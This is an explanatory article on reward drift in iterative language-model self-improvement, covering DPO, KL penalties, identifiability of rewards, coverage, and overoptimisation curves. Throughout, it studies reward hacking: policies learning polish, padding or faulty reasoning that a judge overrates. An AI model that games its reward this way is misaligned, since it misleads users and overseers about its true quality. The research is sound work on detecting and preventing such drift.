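# Reward drift in iterative self-improvement: when a judge's preferences lead open-ended generation away from true quality

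## What is iterative self-improvement, and what does reward drift mean in it?

Iterative self-improvement trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on its own output over repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge decides which are better, and training makes the better ones more likely. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. Comparisons suit this training because people can often say which of two answers they prefer more easily than they can write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classified 340 of them under training loops in which a model produces the data, rewards or teaching signal that updates its own weights.

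In self-improvement, a system helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, and an evaluator determines what counts as better. For a sum, the evaluator can be an answer key. A letter of advice or a short story has no answer key, so the evaluator is a person or, more cheaply, another model. If that evaluator is wrong in a consistent way, training moves the model toward the error, and the next round starts from there. This movement is called reward drift.

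### One round with one prompt

The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The *judge* is the model or person whose verdicts become the reward. *True quality* is what the designers want from an answer, and the reward only approximates it.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty", and the policy randomly samples four different answers. The first is short and correct. The second is also correct and compares the sea to a kettle that leaves scale behind. The third is long, with headings and a confident tone, but gets the source of the salt wrong. The fourth digresses into tides. The judge, a language model with a scoring guide, sees the prompt with each answer and scores them 3, 4, 5 and 2 out of five. It is a reference-free judge, meaning it has no correct answer to compare them with. The highest-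 and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and the other two are discarded. Training then raises the probability of the long answer, including its mistake, and lowers the probability of the one about tides.

This example is invented, but its recipe is close to the one in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Yuan, Pang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, scored each answer three times and averaged the scores to reduce noise. They made no pair when the top and bottom scores tied. Their judge was the policy itself, given a different prompt.

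In the next round, the new policy samples the answers. Long answers with headings are now more common, so the judge may receive three of them and one plain answer, and the pair it produces may no longer contrast the two styles. The procedure never checks whether the first round's verdict was right.

Rounds can also use a separate reward model, which learns from preference data to score any answer. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each round collects new verdicts on the latest policy's answers, trains a new reward model, and then trains a policy to score well under it. The designer must choose whether that policy starts from the previous round's policy, the original model, or a blend of the two.

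### From verdicts to training

To turn verdicts into training, most methods assume that each answer has a hidden score and that preferences follow from the scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are two answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is two points higher, that answer's chance is about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

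Training then looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable weights, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy at the start of training.
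- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over prompts $x$ on the outside and over the policy's own answers $y$ on the inside.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.
- $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

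This objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$: take the reference model's probability for an answer and multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Turned round, the formula expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Put into the Bradley-Terry model, it gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs with no separate reward model:

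$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(x,y^{+}) - h(x,y^{-})\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the loss, which training reduces. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, $y^{+}$ is the winning answer and $y^{-}$ is the losing one. The logarithm $h$ is positive for an answer that training has made more likely and negative for one it has made less likely. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls only to about 0.63, and training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart almost as strongly as at the start. The formula does not include the judge's marks, so a win by 5 to 2 counts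 as much as a win by 3.4 to 3.3.

Many later experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces each one according to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The reference model often changes between rounds too. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, write the standard rule for iterative DPO as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t+1)} = \pi_t$, so the policy from round $t$ becomes the reference for round $t+1$. This loosens the penalty. By the exact solution above, with a fixed reward and complete training in every round, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(K\,r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Four rounds at one penalty therefore end where a single round at a quarter of that penalty would.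 This is an idealisation, because real rounds stop short of complete training and the judge scores new answers each time, but it explains why a penalty that seems strict within each round can let the policy move far from the original model over many rounds. Fu and Xue worry about noise, because a wrong preference learned in one round becomes part of the reference for the next, and the reference model may "gradually drift away from the true preference distribution".

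### Qualitative and quantitative rewards

A reward is qualitative if it comes from a judge's assessment of how good an answer seems, and quantitative if it comes from a measurement outside the judge, such as a test result, a check against a known answer, or a task metric like a program's running time.

A reward can be a number and still be qualitative. A judge's 8 out of 10 is qualitative because it records an impression. A unit test, a small program that checks whether another program gives the right output, is quantitative even though it returns only pass or fail. A detailed scoring guide can make an impression look exact. The guide in *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reserves scores of 1 to 3 for answers with any factual, logical or calculation error, and 4 to 7 for correct answers with small omissions, but the judge has no ground truth to check for errors against. *EvoRS* (2026) describes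 turning the same evaluation into a reward through a continuous score, a checklist of requirements, or points off for specific flaws. The choice changes how the rewards are spread on identical answers, but not the evaluation they are based on.

Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction but set the boundary differently. They use "verifier" only for evaluators with guarantees of soundness, such as proof checkers, and call learned or prompted evaluators judges. They rank tests and benchmarks between the two, as reliable but incomplete. Unit tests provide a quantitative reward, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

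Some rewards combine automatic checks with a model's predictions. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* learned from checks of whether answers were correct, but it scored new answers itself while the language model was being trained. Its scores predict the result of a check, so they can be wrong in ways the check would not be.

### What counts as reward drift

Reward drift is the policy's movement, over training, toward behaviour that scores acceptably or well on the reward but not on true quality. The term has no settled meaning. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) split a reward model's score into a component that reflects preferences people share and a remainder that reflects one dataset's peculiarities, and they call the remainder reward drift. In their sense, a reward model can have drift before any policy trains on it. *General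 Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the meaning used here, and uses "drift" for a policy that gains on one dimension of preference while it gets worse on the others.

The definition uses the word "accepts" because drift can happen without a rising reward. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a run on Spider, a benchmark where a model turns questions into database queries, with a judge's view of quality as the reward. None of the first 400 training answers had a certain faulty format, but 391 of the last 400 did. The benchmark's evaluator rejects that format, and the final model scored 0.0%. The judge still rated 270 of the 391 as more likely good than not. The average reward fell slightly over the run, so a team watching only the reward would have missed the failure. The judge failed to reject the format, though it did not steer the policy toward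 it. In 87% to 98% of the run's groups of four answers, the rewards showed no contrast, so training had little signal to correct the policy.

Researchers can directly measure the gap between reward and correctness when a task has an answer key, which open-ended tasks rarely do. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured this gap on all 25,600 answers in a training run of a small model, using a key withheld from the judge. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. So a policy can change under a judge's reward without drifting, at least over a short run on questions with right answers.

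### Other things called drift

Reward drift can happen under a judge that never changes, although a judge's standards can also shift. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) studies "preference drift", in which the preferences behind a dataset change while it is being collected, so that old judgments no longer match what people want. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge's standards can shift because each round of training also changes the judge's weights.

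In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human standard as the cases it evaluates change. They had in mind deployed chatbots, where users supply the new cases. In iterative training, the policy supplies them, so a drifting policy can cause judge drift in their sense.

KL divergence can also grow without harm. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the policy, and proves that this drift is infinite for a policy that always gives the rewarded answer. Such a policy assigns zero probability to unrewarded answers that have some probability in human language, and a single such zero makes the divergence infinite. If the rewarded answers are correct, the policy has infinite language drift but no reward drift.

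A small KL divergence is little evidence that quality has held up either. If a policy opens every answer with a compliment to the user, where the reference model did so one time in ten, and is otherwise unchanged, its KL divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Wolf and colleagues follow their policies to a divergence of around 200 nats. A judge that rewards compliments could therefore make every answer worse while barely increasing the KL penalty.

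Abilities that the reward does not measure can also decline. Training on essay quality might weaken a model's arithmetic because the training data contained no arithmetic. This is forgetting, and even a perfect judge of essays would not prevent it. Papers do not always distinguish forgetting from reward drift. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) treats "reward hacking, alignment tax, or language drift" as names for one phenomenon, in which reward rises while performance elsewhere falls. The two can also occur together. *Gazal-R1* (2025) links weaker factual recall in a medical reasoning model both to the policy's distance from its starting point and to rewards that favoured long, detailed responses over concise facts. Whatever part of that decline came from rewarding length over facts is reward drift.

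### Misspecification, hacking and over-optimisation

Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward and true quality. It exists before training starts. For example, a judge that overrates headings is misspecified even if nobody trains on its verdicts. Drift begins when a policy shifts toward outputs whose reward differs from their true quality.

Reward hacking is the most familiar form of drift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as a policy finding responses that score highly under the stand-in reward but fail the intended objective, and gives needlessly long answers as an example. The Spider run fits this definition poorly because its reward never climbed, which is one reason to use a broader term. Neither case requires intent. Chen and colleagues treat reward hacking as a special case of what they call the self-confirming loop, in which the model that answers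 and the model that judges share weights and therefore tend to share mistakes. Such errors are hard to notice from within the loop, and *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) adds that a scorer sharing the updated weights shifts along with the policy.

Over-optimisation means training past the point where more reward stops bringing more true quality. Drift can begin well before that point. For example, a policy may learn in the same few rounds both to explain more clearly and to pad its answers. Its answers still improve on balance until further padding hurts quality more than further clarity helps.

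*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Training finds the best available fit on answers from the first policy. After its first training step, the policy produces different answers, and that fit is no longer the best one for them. Even unlimited preference data from the first policy would not fix this.

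## Why do a judge's preferences leave so much undetermined?

Even if a reward model is flexible enough to represent human preferences exactly, many reward functions can reproduce the same verdicts and still disagree about answers that nobody has sampled. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable and prove that for several kinds of data, including comparisons, even an unlimited supply leaves some ambiguity. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. Training in rounds makes that less likely, because each round can lead the policy to produce answers on which those rewards disagree.

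### An example with substance and polish

Suppose we describe each answer by its substance $s$, the amount of correct and useful content, and its polish $p$, how impressive it looks. In round one, the policy samples three answers, which the verdicts rank from lowest to highest as $(s, p) = (1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$. True quality is $s - 0.25p$, so polish does slight harm, as padding might. Training on these verdicts produces a judge that scores answers by $0.2s + 0.8p$.

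| Answer $(s,p)$ | When it appears | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | Round one | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| (2,1) | Round one | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| (3,2) | Round one | 2.50 | 2.2 |
| (0,6) | Judge's favourite in round two | −1.50 | 4.8 |
| (6,0) | Best available in round two | 6.00 | 1.2 |

Both formulas reproduce every ranking from round one. In the next round, the policy can produce an answer with any non-negative $s$ and $p$ for which $s + p$ is at most 6. Training on the judge's score moves it from (3,2) to (0,6), an answer that is all polish. The judge's score rises from 2.2 to 4.8, while true quality falls from 2.5 to −1.5. The available answer with the highest true quality, (6,0), gets a lower score from the judge than the starting answer.

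Each step up the round-one ranking adds one unit of substance ($s$) and one of polish ($p$), so the verdicts show only that the judge values the two together. Any score $as + bp$ with $a + b > 0$ fits these verdicts, however the weight is divided. A learner that weighted the two equally would give (6,0) and (0,6) the same score. More comparisons among the same three answers would not show how much each one matters, however many people took part.

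### What a verdict omits

Most verdicts record which answer won but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm given only such ordinal data can always select the most preferred model from those that training could reach. They illustrate this with two models and three prompts. One model removes a dangerous error from a piece of medical advice, an improvement worth 100 units. The other improves spelling and style on the remaining two prompts, for 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, and the verdicts don't record that the first model's improvement is far larger.

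Preference training can improve a model on some prompts while making it worse on others, because the same weights are used for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they began with, although the overall loss fell.

In principle, the Bradley-Terry model can recover the size of a preference from how often each answer wins, since a narrow preference should produce a more even split. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons with exactly the kind of noise the model assumes are enough to determine the size of reward differences, whereas perfectly consistent comparisons determine only how the answers rank. Whitfill and Slocum argue that frequency is still a poor measure of importance. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake and safe medical advice to dangerous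 advice, so both improvements win nearly 100% of the time. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison for each pair, which is too few to measure how often an answer wins.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay for each improvement, covering more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on wins and losses. The test favours the model trained on the same kind of data, and the payments were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people can report how strong their preferences are and that win-loss data captures this strength badly.

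Knowing the strength of the judge's preferences would not be enough to identify true quality in the substance-and-polish example. If the verdicts showed that each step up the ranking is worth exactly 0.75, we would learn only the sum of the two weights. True quality meets that condition, but so does the score $0.15s + 0.6p$, which is still highest at (0,6).

### Coverage, and why open-ended tasks have less of it

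Comparisons identify differences in reward "only on the covered comparison support", in the words of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which means among the kinds of answer that the comparisons include. Coverage is a measure of how well those answers represent the ones a policy may later produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it as the smallest $C$ for which

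$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C,$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model that wrote the judged answers and $\pi$ is a policy that training might reach. If $C$ is 10, no answer is more than ten times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. A large $C$ means that the new policy may rely on answers the judge has hardly ever seen.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO on a fixed dataset is guaranteed to find the best policy only if a bound of this kind holds for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs the bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference, because it can use fresh samples to measure and control that divergence.

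However, a small KL divergence does not ensure a small $C$. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model and a 1% chance under the new policy, with the other probabilities scaled down proportionally. The divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but the answer has become 10,000 times as likely. A dataset of 10,000 answers from the reference model would probably not contain it.

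In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed how much reward models can disagree outside the covered region. For each of three tasks and each model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out data like the training data, the models' accuracies were nearly the same, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers in summarisation and helpful dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. Training a policy against one of them increased the disagreement. These were small models, with at most 3 billion parameters, but the disagreement persisted as size increased within that range. A high score on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence about how a reward model will behave later. As *Reinforcement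 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues, the reward has to be reliable in the regions that optimisation will reach.

The number of such regions depends on the task. If a reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of an answer, a comparison constrains the weights only along the difference between the two answers' features. When the sampled answers vary in $k$ independent directions, $d - k$ directions stay free regardless of the number of comparisons. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to define coverage in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They compare, direction by direction, how much the features vary under the sampling policy and under the policy that training aims for. In the example, $d$ is 2 but $k$ is only 1, because $s - p$ equals 1 in all three answers, and the direction left free is the one that trades substance for polish.

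When a sum has an answer key, the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches, so the key determines the reward for every possible answer, sampled or not. A letter of advice can be accurate, frank, brief, kind or well suited to its reader in any combination, and a few samples from one policy will tend to share most of their traits. The judge's verdicts on those samples are therefore weak evidence of how it would rate a letter that is much blunter or longer than any of them. An answer key can also leave some things undetermined. If it checks only the final answer, it constrains neither the reasoning nor the style, so a solution can earn the reward with bad reasoning.

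### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this problem a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

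$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy is an improvement under one and a decline under the other, and unhackable if no such change exists. The judge and true quality in the example are hackable because the move from (3,2) to (0,6) is such a change.

Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region in which a policy can shift its probabilities slightly in every direction. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither is trivial (giving every policy the same reward), they must be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. So a stand-in for true quality can never mislead only if it ranks every policy exactly as true quality does or scores them all equally. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward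 that depends only on the current state and action. Discarding policies that score badly on the stand-in reward does not avoid the result, because the policies within any fixed margin of its optimum still contain an open set.

The proof uses linearity, since a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two such sums increase in exactly the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. In the example, replacing one unit of substance with one of polish raises the judge's score by 0.6 and lowers true quality by 1.25.

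Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that with finitely many policies a useful unhackable stand-in for the true reward always exists. They describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth one point. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it omits the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the proof by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. If they do, two linear rewards that each distinguish between policies rank them either identically or in exactly opposite order. The three answers from round one also lie on a line, so the judge's perfect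 record there is weak evidence, since any linear judge that ranked one pair correctly had to rank all of them correctly.

None of this shows that practical training will find the harmful change. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition does not account for how much true quality falls or how likely an optimiser is to make the harmful change. It also counts reversals that hardly matter, such as a dishwashing robot's missed chance to solve climate change. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set. For infinite sets without one, the paper gives an example where its open-set result holds and another where it fails. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy has lower true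 reward than the policy it started from.

### Does sampling more candidates help?

A designer might sample more answers in each round to cover more of the space. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies the risk of doing this in iterative DPO for mathematics. For each problem, the policy writes $N$ solutions, a verifier passes or fails each one, and training pairs a passing solution with a failing one. Some passing solutions are false positives, which reach the expected final answer through faulty reasoning.

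Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the policy solves a problem properly, and $\epsilon$ the verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Among the solutions that pass, the share that is wrong is

$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

The formula does not contain $N$, so drawing more samples for any one problem does not change this share. The risk rises because a larger $N$ adds harder problems, on which the policy passes perhaps once in many attempts.

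Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 5% and that half the problems are easy, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and half are hard, with $\alpha = 0.05$. About 5% of passing solutions to the easy problems are wrong, compared with 49% for the hard ones. Increasing the number of samples per problem from two to sixteen raises the chance of a usable pair from 50% to nearly 100% for an easy problem, and from 18% to 81% for a hard one. Hard problems then make up a larger share of the training set, so the proportion of its winning solutions that are wrong rises from 16% to 24%.

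Human experts re-examined passing solutions in the study and judged 28% to be false positives on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Two language models given the same task found the same trend but far fewer errors. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, flagged only 12.6% in the hardest group. A designer who relied on such a model to audit the training data would have missed most of the false positives.

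The effect on final accuracy is less clear. The table shows the average percentage score on five mathematics benchmarks for ordinary iterative DPO.

| Setting | $N = 2$ | $N = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 training pairs in both cases | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% of answer labels corrupted, after four rounds | 12.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7 | 57.8 |
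| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, without extended reasoning | 33.7 | 36.3 |

More sampling lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by one point, but the difference disappeared when Rao and colleagues held the number of training pairs constant. The Qwen models did as well or better with sixteen samples.

In their most informative experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the correct answers with "0", so that a solution could pass by matching an error. With sixteen samples, the policy found a match for the corrupted label in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two. Yet training with two samples ended far worse. Its performance fell from 20.0% after the first round to 12.7% after the fourth because the policy found too few useful solutions to learn from.

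Rao and colleagues' own method, PACE, starts from two samples. If both fail, the policy receives its failed attempt and the known answer, then writes a correction. PACE keeps the correction only if its reasoning still leads to the answer after the answer has been removed. With corrupted labels, PACE reached 20.4% after four rounds. But it needs a known answer, and the study tested it only on mathematics.

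### The case for exploring

A policy that samples too narrowly has nothing new to learn from. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on competition mathematics for nine rounds, sampling 32 solutions per problem. When the reward checked only the final answer, the variety of correct solutions fell sharply, and the gains shrank with it. Adding a second model's scores for the individual steps preserved the variety. The researchers argue that improvement needs both diverse candidates and a reward that separates good ones from bad, and they warn that very unusual answers can fall outside what a reward model learned to judge. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added a term that rewards exploration to iterative DPO and GRPO. This change improved on the strongest baselines by 1.0% to 1.3% on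 three reasoning benchmarks, and by an average of 1.5% on five tasks unlike the training data.

There is also a theoretical reason to explore. Kim and colleagues show that when each round collects verdicts on the latest policy's answers, coverage of the target improves each round, so each batch is more informative than the last. The number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to $\delta$ then grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$, whereas for any method confined to the original policy's answers it grows with $1/\delta^2$. For an error of 0.01, those factors are about 5 and 10,000.

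The substance-and-polish example shows why fresh samples can be so valuable. Suppose that after the policy reaches (0,6), someone compares that answer with (3,2) and correctly prefers (3,2). Any score $as + bp$ must now satisfy $3a > 4b$ as well as $a + b > 0$. This rules out the learned judge, though a direct measurement of substance might also have done so. Many scores still satisfy both conditions, but the remaining ambiguity is harmless because all of them are highest at (6,0), the best answer available.

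This correction depends on who makes the new comparison. Kim and colleagues assume that verdicts follow the true preferences with only Bradley-Terry noise, and that each batch is large enough. If the judge $0.2s + 0.8p$ compares the two answers, it picks (0,6), and the next round trains on that verdict. Kim and colleagues also note, outside their theory, that repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

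## How does more optimisation turn a small error in the reward into a large loss?

Training favours the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Stronger selection therefore increases both the true quality of the chosen answers and the amount by which the judge overrates them. Even if the judge's errors average zero across all answers, they can be large on the answers that win.

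The simplest kind of selection is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

### Ordinary errors and extreme ones

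Suppose the score is $X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a formula that reduces in this case to

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, half of any score is error on average.

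| Answers sampled | Winner's average score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The score becomes more and more misleading, but true quality keeps rising. Ordinary independent noise makes optimisation less effective without making it harmful.

The result changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average true quality back to that of unselected answers.

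For example, suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. The average quality is 0.75 among answers that score at least 2 and 0.84 among those that score at least 3, but it drops to 0.21 for a minimum score of 10 and 0.02 for a minimum of 100. A quality of 10 practically never occurs, while one answer in a hundred has an error above 10, so a very high score is nearly always due to a large error.

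This is a limiting case, and current reward models do not seem to fit it. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so its experiments use artificially created heavy tails. A judge's mark out of ten is bounded, so it cannot be heavy-tailed.

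Light tails do not make a reward safe, though. The theorem showing good results for light tails assumes that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. In the substance-and-polish example, every score is bounded, but polish takes up room that substance could have used, so the answers that the judge overrates most are the worst ones.

The effect of a reward error depends on which answer is misrated, not just on the size of the error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy with one prompt. Underrating a worse-than-average answer usually does no harm. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because the policy might otherwise settle on it before finding a better one. Errors on very unlikely answers have almost no effect, but the proof guarantees this only below a probability that shrinks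 exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) gives a more favourable result. If a judge's estimated preference probability is within $\epsilon$ of the true value for every pair, its best and worst picks from a very large sample are in the right order with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. A small average error is not enough, because the judge can still be badly wrong about the few answers that get selected.

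### The standard curves

Using human labels to measure true quality at every stage of optimisation is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a simulation. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for true quality and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, by best-of-$n$ sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They set the original policy's average gold score to zero and the standard deviation to one.

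With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the original policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The coefficients are fitted separately for each method, and these $\beta$s are unrelated to the price of KL divergence in the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the force that later reverses it. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

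- For best-of-$n$, $\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}} d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/(2\beta_{\text{bon}})$. The gain returns to zero at twice that distance.
- For reinforcement learning, $\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\text{RL}} = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$. The gain returns to zero at $e$, or about 2.7, times that distance.

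For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - (n-1)/n$, which depends only on the number of samples $n$. The next table uses the illustrative values $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.2$, which do not come from any experiment.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
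| 2.5 (peak) | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so stopping somewhat early loses little of the gain. In this example, best-of-$n$ would need an impractically large number of samples to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this practical limit, because each update starts from the previous policy. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

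However, the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

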